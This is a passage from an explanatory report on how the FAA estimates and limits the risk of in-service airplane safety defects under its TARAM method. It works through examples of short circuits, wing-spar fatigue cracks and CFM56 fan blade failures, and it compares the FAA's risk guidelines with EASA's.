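Analysts of nuclear power plants model shared causes of this kind explicitly. TARAM has no such model, and the National Academies committee found that FAA engineers dealt with dependence by estimating the conditional probability directly, from service data or their own judgment. Direct estimation works if there are enough data, but for airplane accidents there usually aren't. In the FAA's presentations to the committee, judgment was the main substitute for data.

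### A design error in every airplane

Unlike a part failure, a design error has no frequency, because it is present on every airplane all the time. The FAA tells engineers to use the frequency of another significant event in the chain instead, and to include the probability of each step from the design error to the unsafe outcome.

Suppose an airplane's software shows the wrong altitude whenever the electrical power briefly drops out. The probability of a wrong reading is one given an interruption, so the engineer would use the frequency of power interruptions. If they happen once in 50,000 flight hours, and one wrong reading in 10,000 ends in a crash, the crash rate is (1 ÷ 50,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000), or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

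The method works only if the engineer knows what triggers the error. If the software also fails after a sensor fault that nobody has thought of, the calculation will leave out any resulting crashes. The National Academies found that TARAM had no documented approach for estimating the probability of software errors, particularly hidden errors and those that worsen an emergency already under way. The draft's advice on permanent conditions applies to a known design error.

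### Worked example: a short circuit above the cabin ceiling

The draft has two worked examples, both with invented airplanes. In one, a manufacturer called ACME reports smoke and sparks from the control unit of the passenger entertainment system on its Model 10P. A capacitor had short-circuited inside the unit, which sits above the cabin ceiling. The FAA engineer finds eight earlier short circuits of the same kind. The unit's metal case is meant to keep a fire from spreading, but in one of the nine events the short circuit burned through it.

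The engineer takes the short circuit as the condition under study and an uncontrolled crash as the unsafe outcome. Nothing suggests that older units fail more often, so the frequency is a simple division:

F = 9 ÷ 8,640,000 flight hours = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That is one short circuit in every 960,000 hours. ACME expects to build the airplane for another three years, and the model retires at 30 on average, so the last airplanes will leave service in about 33 years, or 12,053 days. The fleet has 562 airplanes now but will average 335 over that time, and each flies 2.1 hours a day:

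Exposure = 2.1 × 335 × 12,053 = 8.48 million flight hours

Expected short circuits = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 8.48 million = 8.8

The fleet has almost as many hours left to fly as it has already flown, so the forecast number of events is close to the nine that have happened so far.

A short circuit causes a crash only if three more things go wrong. The short circuit must burn through the case, which happened in one event out of nine. The burn-through must start a fire that the crew cannot control. No such fire has occurred, so the engineer asks senior colleagues and assumes one such fire in 20 burn-throughs. The fire must bring the airplane down. Dust and other flammable material often collect near these units, and the cabin crew cannot easily reach the units, so the engineer puts the chance of a crash after such a fire at nine in ten.

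CP = 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005

One short circuit in 200 would therefore end in a crash, and 8.8 short circuits would lead to 0.044 crashes. Since that number is small, it is also roughly the probability of a crash, a little over 4% across the 33 years. (The same reading would make no sense for the 8.8 short circuits, because a probability cannot exceed one.) The FAA's figure for the fatal injury ratio in an uncontrolled crash is 0.68, which gives:

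Fleet risk = 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68 = 0.03 weighted events

Individual risk = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.005 × 0.68 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The airplane has 74 passenger seats and four crew seats, so 0.03 weighted events come to about 2.3 expected deaths. The engineer uses weighted events because the airplane carries fewer than 150 people. The fleet risk of 0.03 is above the FAA's guideline of 0.02, while the individual risk is far below its guideline of one in ten million. In the example, the engineer concludes that the fleet risk alone appears to warrant an AD.

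The number of short circuits cancels out of this result because it is both the numerator of the frequency and the denominator of the conditional probability. If the fleet had suffered 90 short circuits instead of nine, and still one burn-through, the estimate would have been the same. It depends on that one burn-through and two judgments about fire. The engineer could have taken the burn-through as the condition under study, with a frequency of one in 8.64 million hours and a conditional probability of 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.045, and reached the same 0.03 weighted events.

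The same cancellation makes it easy to spot a double count. An engineer who started from the rate of burn-throughs but kept the one-in-nine factor in the chain would get 0.003 weighted events, which is well within the guideline, and might close the case.

The draft's worksheet gives the chance of an uncontrolled fire as one in four, but its text gives one in 20. The worksheet's conditional probability of 0.005 fits only the figure in the text. With one in four, the conditional probability would be 0.025 and the fleet risk 0.15 weighted events, both five times as high.

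### Parts that wear out

A capacitor that fails at random is no more likely to fail next year than this year, but metal that bends on every flight gradually becomes more likely to crack. Multiplying a constant frequency by the remaining hours would then understate the risk of an aging fleet. Engineers model such failures with the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. In its basic form, it has two parameters:

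Share of parts failed by age t = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The characteristic life, η (eta), is the age by which about 63% of the parts have failed. The shape parameter, β (beta), describes how the risk changes with age. If β is about 1, the risk is constant, as in the capacitor example. If β is below 1, parts fail mostly when new. Early failures are uncommon in airliner fleets and usually come from a bad production batch, so the engineer counts only the airplanes with parts from that batch. If β is above 1, the risk rises as parts wear out.

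The hazard function gives the failure rate at a given age for parts that have survived until then:

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

When β is 4, a typical value for cracks in aluminum, the hazard rises with the cube of age, so a part is eight times as likely to fail on its 40,000th flight as on its 20,000th.

Two new variables replace frequency and exposure in the risk formulas. Defect airplanes (DA) is the number of airplanes that would develop the failure during the period if nobody found it first. Not detected (ND) is the chance that a defect goes undetected until it causes an accident or an obvious major failure.

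Fleet risk in weighted events = DA × ND × CP × FIR

Individual risk = ND × h × CP × FIR

To calculate DA, the engineer adds up every airplane's chance of failing between now and retirement, given that it has survived so far. That chance is [P(t + Δt) − P(t)] ÷ [1 − P(t)], where P(t) is the share of airplanes that have failed by age t and Δt is the flying the airplane has left. The formula assumes that a repaired airplane does not crack again in the same place. The formula for random failures instead assumes that mechanics replace a broken part with another of the same kind, which can also fail.

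The National Academies explain that the engineer calculates individual risk from the hazard of the oldest airplane at the end of the period, because the danger to passengers is greatest on that airplane at that time.

The probability that a defect goes undetected is often the hardest input to estimate. The FAA warns in the draft that engineers tend to set it too high. Mechanics have found almost all fatigue cracks before an accident, many of them by chance during other work, so the probability is usually far below one. It can still be close to one if a crack grows quickly from detectable to dangerous and no one is required to look for it. Engineers may need the manufacturer's crack growth analysis to estimate the probability. The National Academies found no documented, consistent process for sharing such data, so each manufacturer could decide how much to provide.

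### Few failures and uninspected airplanes

With only a few cracks, an engineer cannot reliably estimate both the characteristic life and the shape parameter of the curve. The usual solution is a Weibayes analysis, in which the engineer assumes the shape parameter from experience with the same material and calculates only the characteristic life. The draft refers readers to *The New Weibull Handbook* (Abernethy, 2023) for the technique. *Analysis of Three Approaches for Estimation of Uncorrected Fleet Risk* (Everdij, Smeltink and Roelen, 2018), a study for the FAA, sets the dividing line between estimating both parameters and using Weibayes at 20 failures.

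For fatigue cracks, the FAA has engineers use a β of 4 for aluminum, 3 for titanium and lower-strength steel, and 2.2 for high-strength steel. The characteristic life then follows from the ages of all the airplanes:

η = [(t₁^β + t₂^β + … + tₙ^β) ÷ r]^(1/β)

Here r is the number of failures, and the sum includes the airplanes that have not failed. Each airplane that has flown a long time without failing lengthens the estimated life. The method is sound only if the engineer understands the type of failure, because a wrong β distorts the forecast.

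However, an uninspected airplane may have cracks that nobody has found. If the engineer defines failure as any crack, uninspected airplanes cannot count as survivors, and the analysis can include only the few that have been inspected. Everdij and colleagues write that using only those airplanes would greatly overestimate the risk.

Under TARAM, the engineer therefore defines failure as damage large enough to cause an accident under routine loads. An uninspected airplane may have a small crack, but it has not had an accident, so it counts as a survivor. The engineer then adjusts the age of each airplane according to what is known about it:

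- For an airplane with a crack, the engineer adds the time the crack would have needed to reach accident size and counts the airplane as a failure.
- For an airplane that passed an inspection, the engineer adds the time a crack would need to grow from barely detectable to accident size and counts it as a survivor.
- For an airplane that nobody has inspected, the engineer uses its present age and counts it as a survivor.

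A more refined version adds a third Weibull parameter, a minimum age before which no airplane can have accident-size damage. This age is the time a crack needs to grow from detectable to accident size. The FAA calls this version the best practice, provided the fleet is old enough that the engineer need not leave out too many young airplanes. Everdij and colleagues found in simulations that the third parameter improved accuracy, though the results were slightly too high when the fleet had no undiscovered cracks.

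They also examined a rival method called TARA (Transport Airplane Risk Analysis), which some FAA offices used. Its flowcharts and spreadsheets made it easier for different engineers to get the same answer. But TARA did not tie each crack to a particular size, and the researchers found mathematical errors in the method. They estimated that its uncertainty was significantly larger than TARAM's and recommended TARAM with the third parameter. They also criticized the 2011 TARAM handbook because important guidance was hidden in the examples at the back. The 2025 draft puts the rules on accident-size damage in the main text.

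### Worked example: a cracked wing spar

The draft's other example concerns 53 old Aves Model 57F cargo airplanes. Ground staff saw signs of fuel leaking from the rear spar, the beam along the back of the wing, and investigators found a crack in the lower part of the spar. Two more leaks on other airplanes led investigators to two more cracks. Aves tested the parts in a laboratory and found metal fatigue, so the engineer treats the problem as wear-out. Wing fatigue usually depends more on the number of flights than on the hours flown, so the engineer measures age in flights.

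The outcome is the breakup of the airplane in flight under routine loads. The FAA warns that engineers occasionally use the crack length at which the wing would fail at limit load, the highest load expected in service, and then multiply by the small chance of meeting such a load. This greatly underestimates the risk, because an undetected crack keeps growing until an ordinary load breaks the wing.

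With three failures, the engineer uses Weibayes with a β of 4 for aluminum. The three cracks would have needed about 5,000 more flights to reach accident size, so the engineer adds 5,000 to the age at which each was found. The characteristic life is then 64,180 flights. Without this adjustment it would be 63,506, about 1% lower. The difference is small because the adjustment affects only three of the 53 airplanes.

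The figure can be roughly checked. The airplanes average 34.7 years old and make 2.4 flights a day, so a typical one has made about 30,400 flights. If all 53 had made that number, the characteristic life would be (53 × 30,400⁴ ÷ 3)^(1/4), or about 62,300 flights. The draft's result differs slightly because the airplanes' actual ages vary.

The fleet is expected to retire at 43 years, when a typical airplane will have made about 37,700 flights. The Weibull formula, with a characteristic life of 64,180, gives such an airplane a 6.6% chance of reaching accident-size damage in its remaining years. Across 53 airplanes, about 3.5 would be expected to reach that damage. The FAA gets a DA of 3.2 by using each airplane's actual age.

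The uninspected airplanes have a large effect on this number. If the engineer had counted only the three cracked airplanes, and they too were of average age, the characteristic life would be about 30,400 flights. The forecast would then show 39 of the 53 airplanes developing accident-size damage before they retire.

Ground staff had found all three cracks from their fuel leaks, which suggests that a crack seldom grows to a dangerous size without anyone seeing it. The engineer estimates that one crack in 20 would be missed, so ND is 0.05. The conditional probability is 1 because an undetected crack leads directly to a breakup, and the fatal injury ratio is 1 because nobody would survive.

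Fleet risk = 3.2 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.16 weighted events

With an average of four people on board, a fleet risk of 0.16 weighted events means 0.64 expected deaths, and it is eight times the guideline of 0.02. The draft's text instead gives a fleet risk of 0.17 and a guideline of 0.04. The 0.04 is probably left over from the 2011 handbook, which used it for fleets that did not mainly carry passengers.

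For individual risk, the draft's hazard for the oldest airplane at retirement is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵:

Individual risk = 0.05 × 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 × 1 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶

The worksheet gives this as a risk per flight hour, but the hazard appears to be per flight. On the fitted curve, an airplane reaches a hazard of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight at about 56,000 flights, which is plausible for the most heavily used airplane in the fleet, which would have made 3.6 flights a day. If the hazard were per hour, the airplane would have about 78,000 flights, roughly twice the average at retirement. The FAA tells engineers to convert the result to a risk per flight hour before comparing it with the guideline. At the fleet's average of 2.7 hours per flight, the risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or eight times the individual guideline of 10⁻⁷. The condition therefore exceeds the guideline in either unit.

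## The risk guidelines and the time allowed for repair

An engineer who has worked out the fleet risk and the individual risk compares both with a short table of numbers. Some of the numbers help the review board judge whether a condition needs a mandatory fix. The others concern how long the fleet can keep flying until operators have installed it. The FAA's 2025 draft handbook has these values:

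| Measure | 150 or more occupants | Fewer than 150 occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life, without a fix | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |
| Individual risk, without a fix | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| Fleet risk during the control program | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident | 1 death | 0.0067 weighted events |
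| Individual risk at which to consider urgent action | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour |
| Individual risk at which passenger service should stop | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |

A fleet risk of 0.02 weighted events is equivalent to a one-in-50 chance of one crash that kills everyone on board over the fleet's remaining flying. At the individual guideline of one in 10 million per flight hour, someone who spent 100 hours a year on affected airplanes would have a one-in-100,000 chance each year of dying because of the condition.

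### Deaths and weighted events

The two fleet scales are equivalent at 150 occupants, because 3 ÷ 150 = 0.02. On a smaller airplane, 0.02 weighted events amounts to fewer than three deaths. On a larger one, three deaths amounts to less than 0.02 weighted events, such as 0.0075 with 400 people on board. The draft therefore always applies the stricter scale.

The choice of scale decides the result in the capacitor example, in which short circuits above the cabin ceiling could start a fire. The fleet risk is 0.03 weighted events, which exceeds the guideline of 0.02. Measured in deaths, the same risk is about 2.3, which would be within the guideline of three. The condition would still go to the review board, since 2.3 is more than two-thirds of three, but the engineer would have a weaker case for a directive.

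Without the scale of weighted events, the FAA would tolerate more crashes of airplanes that carry fewer people, so people on small airplanes would have much less protection than people on large ones. For example, three expected deaths on a cargo airplane with four people on board equal three-quarters of a crash that kills everyone.

The draft is unclear about failures that endanger only a few seats. For these, the engineer counts only the people in danger as exposed occupants, and that number determines which scale applies. Under a literal reading, a failure that always kills one person on a 180-seat airplane has one exposed occupant, so the limit is 0.02 weighted events, or 0.02 deaths. An engineer who chose the scale by airplane size would allow three deaths, 150 times as many. The FAA says the guidelines apply to such failures but does not address this difference.

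### Why the FAA uses both fleet and individual risk

A fleet limit alone would give little protection to people who fly on rare aircraft types. Suppose a fault causes a business jet to crash once in 200,000 flight hours, killing everyone on board. Only five of these jets are left, and together they will fly 2,000 more hours. The fleet risk is 2,000 ÷ 200,000, or 0.01 weighted events, which is half the guideline. But the individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 50 times its guideline and high enough for the FAA to consider urgent action if the jets carried commercial passengers.

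Engineers who used only an individual risk limit would miss small risks spread over a great deal of flying. Suppose 5,000 airliners with 180 occupants each have 60,000 hours left to fly, and a fault causes one crash per billion hours. Over the remaining 300 million hours, the expected number of crashes is 0.3. At the FAA's ratio of 0.68 deaths per occupant in an uncontrolled crash, about 37 deaths would be expected, which is 12 times the fleet guideline. The individual risk is 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, less than a hundredth of the individual guideline.

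For almost any airliner fleet, the fleet guideline is stricter than the individual guideline. If the failure rate is constant and every flight has the same risk, fleet risk in weighted events is individual risk multiplied by flight hours. A condition exactly at the individual limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore reaches the fleet limit of 0.02 weighted events after 200,000 flight hours. Three airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would pass that total in about 22 years. The individual guideline matters mainly for tiny fleets, fleets near retirement, and the few flights that are much more dangerous than average.

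### Adding up many conditions

Each guideline applies to one condition at a time, though an airplane type can have many conditions at once. The National Academies found no documentation on when or how engineers should add up the risks of different conditions on the same type. Fifty conditions, each just within the guideline of 0.02 weighted events, would add up to about one expected crash with no survivors. Ten conditions, each just within the individual risk guideline, would together expose a passenger to a risk of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, the level at which the FAA considers urgent action for a single condition.

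Certification deals with this problem by dividing one total, 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, among all the failure conditions. In service, the guideline allows a single condition an individual risk of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly what certification allows for all of them together. The comparison is approximate because certification limits are based on accidents, while individual risk is a passenger's chance of death.

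The accident record suggests that most conditions are far below the limit. The average risk of death on US transport airplanes is around 10⁻⁸ per flight hour from all causes, according to the National Academies. It could not be that low if a typical airliner had several conditions close to 10⁻⁷. However, the industry average could be low even if an uncommon type had many problems at once, and the FAA could find such a type only by adding up the risks from its conditions.

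### Where the numbers came from

The FAA based the 2011 guidelines largely on its own past decisions. During a long trial of the in-service safety process, some branches calculated risks and compared them with the decisions they had made. The two agreed well, and the handbook cited this as evidence that the guidelines matched the "historic level of safety" that airworthiness directives had maintained. The FAA also used accident data from 2002 to 2006, and the handbook called the fleet guideline "a very general estimate of safety during this period".

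This method makes new decisions consistent with old ones, but it cannot show that the old ones were right. If the branches had been too tolerant of some kind of failure, the guidelines would preserve the mistake. The National Academies noted that the FAA had not updated the justification for the numbers in a decade. The draft states only that the values reflect the agency's risk management policies "to the extent possible".

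The individual guidelines are multiples of the average risk from all causes, which is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The basic guideline is ten times that average, the level for urgent action is 100 times, and the level at which passenger service should stop is 1,000 times. On a two-hour flight at the highest level, a passenger would have a one-in-50,000 chance of dying from the condition.

These individual levels are the same in the 2011 handbook and the draft, but several fleet guidelines are stricter in the draft:

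- **Cargo and other non-passenger fleets.** The 2011 limit on uncorrected fleet risk was 0.04 weighted events for fleets that did not mainly carry passengers. In the draft it is 0.02 or three deaths, depending on size.
- **Large passenger airplanes.** The 2011 limit was 0.02 weighted events whatever the size, which allowed eight expected deaths on a type with 400 occupants. The draft allows three.
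- **Repairs to small airplanes.** The 2011 limit during a control program was three deaths for every type. For an airplane with 50 occupants, that was 0.06 weighted events, three times what the draft allows.

### Guidelines that do not compel action

The draft states that the guideline values are not "risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". The review board can therefore recommend a fix for a condition below them or accept a condition above them. In the capacitor example, the FAA notes that the risk was not far above the guideline, so mitigating considerations could have changed the engineer's recommendation, but there were none.

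One reason for this flexibility is that confidence in the calculations varies widely. The capacitor result depends on one burned case and two judgments about fire, while a calculation for a common failure may draw on hundreds of events. A single cutoff would give both results the same weight. It would also give manufacturers a strong reason to seek small changes to an estimate, because moving a result from 0.021 to 0.019 would remove the need for a fix.

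The board also considers factors that the numbers leave out. According to the National Academies, the FAA's Seattle office, which oversees Boeing's airplanes in production, has a manual that lists other criteria for an unsafe condition, including lessons from past accidents, the danger to maintenance workers, and whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The staff also estimate how many fatal events to expect, to help the board in cases where the public might lose confidence in flying. The draft has no guideline for nonfatal injuries because they vary too much for one number, so the manager of the responsible branch decides case by case.

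The FAA has no numerical threshold for grounding a fleet. The Administrator, who heads the agency, makes that decision, and the National Academies agreed that engineers should not be given one. In an emergency, the Administrator may have to decide before anyone can calculate the risk reliably.

Numbers have much more influence over the schedule. The National Academies found that the review board judged the urgency and priority of fixes solely by two TARAM results: the fleet risk over the next 90 days and the time until the fleet reaches the control program guideline. No document explained how the board should weigh anything else.

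### The control program

The FAA accepts some risk until a fix is in place, because grounding every fleet with a known defect would stop much of air travel. A control program is the set of corrective actions and their schedule. It starts when the review board decides that a condition needs a mandatory fix, and it covers developing the fix, making the rule, and giving operators time to comply.

Engineers estimate the average time an airplane will fly before it is repaired. If operators have two years to comply and no better estimate is available, engineers assume an average of one year. In the capacitor example, the manufacturer needs a year to supply new circuit boards, and the FAA writes the rule during that same year. The average time is therefore one year plus half of the two-year compliance period, or two years.

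Flights made before the board's decision do not count toward the control program. If the FAA takes two years to recognize a problem, the calculation leaves out passengers' exposure to it during those two years.

The fleet limit for a control program is the same three deaths or 0.02 weighted events that the FAA uses for the fleet's whole remaining life. It therefore leaves very little time to repair a dangerous condition and a great deal of time to repair a borderline one. Suppose a fleet of constant size will fly for 30 years, and a fault would kill 300 people in that time if unrepaired. The fleet would reach three deaths after 1% of the period, or about 110 days. If the fault would kill four people instead, the fleet would reach three deaths after more than 22 years.

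The FAA draft treats the time allowed by the guideline as a maximum, not a target, and tells the board to correct unacceptable risk "as soon as reasonably practical", taking account of parts supply and regular maintenance visits. For a borderline condition, this instruction is the only real limit on delay. If a program will exceed the guideline, the board should know and agree.

Individual risk separately limits how long a repair can wait. Above 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the FAA should consider urgent action and keep commercial passenger flights to a minimum. Above 10⁻⁵, transport airplanes should not carry commercial passengers for any length of time. The FAA does not calculate available time for urgent directives, because the legal procedure sets their schedule.

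After a catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, the FAA lowers the fleet limit for the initial response to one expected death, or 0.0067 weighted events (one death divided by 150 occupants). With 180 people on board, one expected death corresponds to a one-in-180 chance of a second crash that kills everyone. The draft gives no reason for the reduction, but a first accident does prove that the chain of events can end in a crash, which engineers could otherwise only estimate.

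### Calculating the available time

The available time, which the draft calls Management Time for Control Program, is the number of days until the fleet uses up the control program guideline. For an airplane with fewer than 150 occupants, the engineer finds the time that satisfies this equation:

0.02 = F × U × Σ × time × CP × FIR

The inputs are the same as for fleet risk. In the capacitor example, there are 562 airplanes flying 2.1 hours a day:

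Risk per day = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.1 × 562 × 0.005 × 0.68 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ weighted events

Available time = 0.02 ÷ (4.2 × 10⁻⁶) = about 4,800 days, or 13 years

The draft's shortcut for a first guess, 1.8 × 78 occupants ÷ the 90-day risk of 0.029 deaths, gives almost the same answer. But the draft's worksheet lists 400 days, about one-twelfth of the calculated time.

Other numbers on the same worksheet also show that 400 days is wrong. The worksheet gives the risk during the two-year control program as 0.003 weighted events. If the fleet reached 0.02 in 400 days, it could not have accumulated only 0.003 after 730 days. A note beside the 0.003 says it is "very close to the guideline of 0.02", although it is less than a sixth of the guideline.

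The true time is longer than 4,800 days, because the fleet will start to shrink when production ends in three years. If the fleet then shrank steadily to zero over 30 years, it would reach the guideline after about 5,800 days. The error would do no harm in this case, since the planned program lasts only two years and would lead to about 0.24 expected deaths. But an engineer who used the worksheet's method for a more dangerous condition might set the wrong deadline.

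The error in the wing spar example, which involves cracked cargo airplanes, is more serious. The draft calls the planned control program acceptable because its fleet risk of 0.035 weighted events is below the outdated guideline of 0.04, but that risk is 75% above the current guideline of 0.02.

The available time in this example is also too long, because the engineer calculated 782 days using 0.04 instead of 0.02. With 0.02, the draft's shortcut gives about 420 days, but the planned average is 726. The FAA would have to shorten the program by roughly 300 days or order an interim inspection to reduce the risk sooner.

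The example also gives two reasons to consider an urgent inspection. The first is that the individual risk during the program, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, is above the urgent level of 10⁻⁶, although that guideline applies to passenger service and these are cargo airplanes. But this figure appears to be per flight, like the hazard it comes from. At 2.7 hours per flight, it is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is below the urgent level. The second reason, which still holds, is that an expected 0.7 airplanes would develop accident-size damage during the program if nobody found the cracks.

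When several fixes need the same staff, the FAA ranks them by the risk over the next 90 days. A formula converts this risk into a priority rating, which rises by two points for each tenfold increase in risk. The engineer calculates one rating from deaths and another from weighted events, then uses the higher. Here too, the two scales meet at 150 occupants.

The spar has a higher rating than the capacitor, about 18.7 against 16.7, although the capacitor would be expected to cause more deaths in those 90 days. The capacitor affects a larger fleet with more people on each airplane, but a total loss is about ten times as likely in the spar fleet.

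### The engine method

For engines, the FAA uses a method older than TARAM. In 1991 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, set up a working group that sorted ten years of engine, propeller and auxiliary power unit events by cause and by their effect on the airplane. The FAA started using the results in 1994. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessments of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations* (2003), an advisory circular known as AC 39-8, sets out the current method. It covers the whole powerplant, including the pylons, so it would probably apply to the engine mount that failed on the MD-11.

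Engineers using AC 39-8 forecast the number of events at each of five hazard levels, from minor to catastrophic, without multiplying by the number of people on board. The level depends on what happened to the airplane, so a burst engine disk can be a level 1 event on one flight and a level 5 on another. Engineers use the record of past events to estimate the chance that a given failure will reach a given level. For an uncorrected condition, the forecast usually covers 20 years or 60,000 flight hours, or less if the fleet will retire sooner.

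Unlike TARAM, AC 39-8 defines an unsafe condition, though only for its own purposes, as one that, if not corrected, is reasonably expected to cause one or more serious injuries. Serious injuries include a broken leg or more than 48 hours in the hospital, so a failure can be unsafe under AC 39-8 even if it never kills anyone.

The definition also brings in the certification standards. Under the 2003 text, a condition is unsafe only if its probability is unacceptable under both the circular's long-term risk guidelines and the intent of the design standards. Under the FAA's proposed replacement, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*, a condition is unsafe if its probability "does not meet both" the guidelines and the standards. A reader could take this to mean that failing one test is enough, which would classify more conditions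 as unsafe. The FAA presents the replacement mainly as an update of data and terms, so the change may be unintended.

The 2003 circular also has a note that a condition "is no longer considered to be unsafe" while a control program under its guidelines is addressing it. Adopting a repair schedule does not itself make the engine less likely to fail, but the note makes sense if "unsafe" means a risk that nobody has agreed to accept. The proposed replacement omits the note, but the FAA still lists the 2003 circular as active.

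Engineers using this method count types of malfunction by cause, which makes the problem of adding up conditions easier to see. A metal flaw that affects disks in two stages of an engine is one type, but a single disk that can fail from a metal flaw, fatigue or corrosion has three. Each of the three could be within the limit while the disk's total risk was well above it.

AC 39-8 is more explicit than TARAM about acting before anyone can calculate the risk. Its example is an accident in which a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow an airplane after landing, deployed in flight and the pilot lost control. Investigators could not readily explain the deployment or the loss of control. The FAA could still remove the danger by having operators lock the reversers, which allowed time for the investigation without exposing passengers to the risk. Operators could unlock them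 once regular checks of the system were in place, and a redesign followed.

### European reaction times

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA's counterpart in Europe, links the failure rate directly to a deadline. Guidance that accompanies its certification rules gives an average reaction time for each estimated rate of catastrophe. These are three of its values for large airplanes:

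| Catastrophe rate per flight hour | Average reaction time |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours, or about 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours, or about 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours, enough to return to base |

The catastrophe rate multiplied by the time allowed for repair is always 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so each airplane has the same chance of a catastrophe, about one in 6,700, during any one repair period. An airplane that flew 60,000 hours at a rate of one fatal accident per 10 million hours would have a 0.6% chance of a fatal accident in its lifetime, and the risk during each repair period would be 2.5% of that.

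The European table bases the time allowed for repair on the risk to a single airplane, while the FAA's fleet guideline uses the risk to the whole fleet. Suppose a fault causes one crash in 10 million flight hours on an airliner that carries 180 occupants and flies 3,000 hours a year, and 68% of them die in such a crash. The European table allows six months regardless of fleet size. The FAA's limit of three deaths allows about 30 days for a fleet of 1,000 and about four years for a fleet of 20.

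The European table could allow many deaths in a large fleet before the deadline. The 1,000 airplanes would have about 18 expected deaths in six months. The FAA's fleet guideline could leave the same few passengers in a small fleet exposed for years, and only the individual guidelines and the instruction to act as soon as practical would prevent that. The two approaches roughly agree at the top of the scale, where both keep an airplane with a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour out of normal service.

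### The CFM56-7B fan blades

A control program is hardest to defend when someone dies before the fix is complete. On August 27, 2016, a fan blade broke off in the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 flying from New Orleans to Orlando. Debris from the engine's inlet punctured the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed at Pensacola and nobody was hurt. The engine was a CFM56-7B, made by CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric and Safran. A fatigue crack had grown in the blade's root, the part that slots into the central disk.

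In 2017 CFM recommended ultrasonic inspections, and that August the FAA proposed an AD to require them on about 220 engines on US-registered airplanes. EASA issued its own directive in March 2018 and gave operators nine months to inspect. The FAA had still not issued a final rule when, on April 17, 2018, a blade of the same type broke on Southwest Flight 1380 from New York to Dallas. Part of the engine's cowl hit the fuselage near a window, the window came out, and a passenger died.

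Three days later the FAA issued an emergency AD. Operators had 20 days to inspect every blade that had made at least 30,000 flights. This affected 352 engines in the United States and 681 worldwide. The blade that broke on Flight 1380 had made about 32,600 flights, and the one that broke in 2016 had made about 38,000.

The extra failure cannot by itself explain the cut in the schedule from many months to 20 days. In a Weibayes calculation with a fixed shape parameter, the estimated hazard is proportional to the number of failures, so a second failure roughly doubles the hazard and halves the available time. The estimated consequences must have changed too. The NTSB found that the blade had hit the fan case at a spot critical to the strength of the cowl, and pieces of the cowl then broke away. An engineer who assumed that the engine case would protect the cabin from a broken blade would put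 the chance of a death close to zero and calculate a very long available time.

One death does not prove that the FAA broke its own guidelines, because any control program that takes time carries some chance of an accident. If the FAA ran 100 programs, each with a 1% chance of a fatal accident, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one. The tighter limit after a first accident would not have applied either, even under TARAM, because the 2016 failure was not a catastrophe.

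There is still a good case that the FAA should have acted sooner. The 2016 failure had already shown that debris could pierce the fuselage. The usual blade inspection was also weak. The NTSB concluded that the crack on Flight 1380 was most likely undetectable when mechanics last overhauled the blade in 2012. Until the FAA made its rule final, US operators had no legal duty to carry out the proposed inspections.

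A faster rule might not have saved the passenger, however. The 2017 proposal covered only some of the engines, and under a nine-month deadline like EASA's, the blade could legally have kept flying. Urgent inspections of the oldest blades, like those the FAA ordered in 2018, would have had a better chance of preventing the death. But in 2017 the FAA knew of only one such accident, involving a blade that had made 38,000 flights. If it had set the cutoff at 35,000 flights, operators would not have had to inspect the blade that failed on Flight 1380.

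## Uncertain inputs and the 737 MAX assessment

TARAM multiplies its inputs, so if any input is three times too high, the calculated fleet risk is also three times too high. Some inputs, such as the hours a fleet has flown, come from good records. Others are an engineer's judgment about something that has happened once or not at all, and sometimes one such judgment determines whether a condition is above the guideline.

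### One assumption in the capacitor example

In the FAA's example of short circuits above a cabin ceiling, the fleet risk is 0.03 weighted events, against a guideline of 0.02. Nine short circuits had led to one burn-through of the metal case and no uncontrolled fire. The engineer therefore had to assume how often a burn-through would start such a fire, and chose one in 20. The fleet risk rises and falls in proportion to that figure:

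| Assumed chance of an uncontrolled fire after a burn-through | Fleet risk (weighted events) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 (on the draft's worksheet) | 0.15 | Seven and a half times the guideline |
| 1 in 20 (in the draft's text) | 0.03 | One and a half times the guideline |
| 1 in 30 | 0.02 | At the guideline |
| 1 in 45 | 0.013 | At two-thirds of the guideline |

Below the last of these values, the engineer could close the case without sending it to the review board. Because the fleet has had only one burn-through, it would be hard to justify accepting one in 20 as plausible but rejecting one in 45.

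The burn-through rate comes from data but is hardly more certain. The exact 95% confidence interval for a rate estimated from one burn-through in nine is 0.3% to 48%, which is roughly the range of true rates that would make such a result unsurprising. With the other inputs unchanged, the fleet risk could range from 0.0008 to 0.13 weighted events, or from about one twenty-fifth of the guideline to more than six times it.

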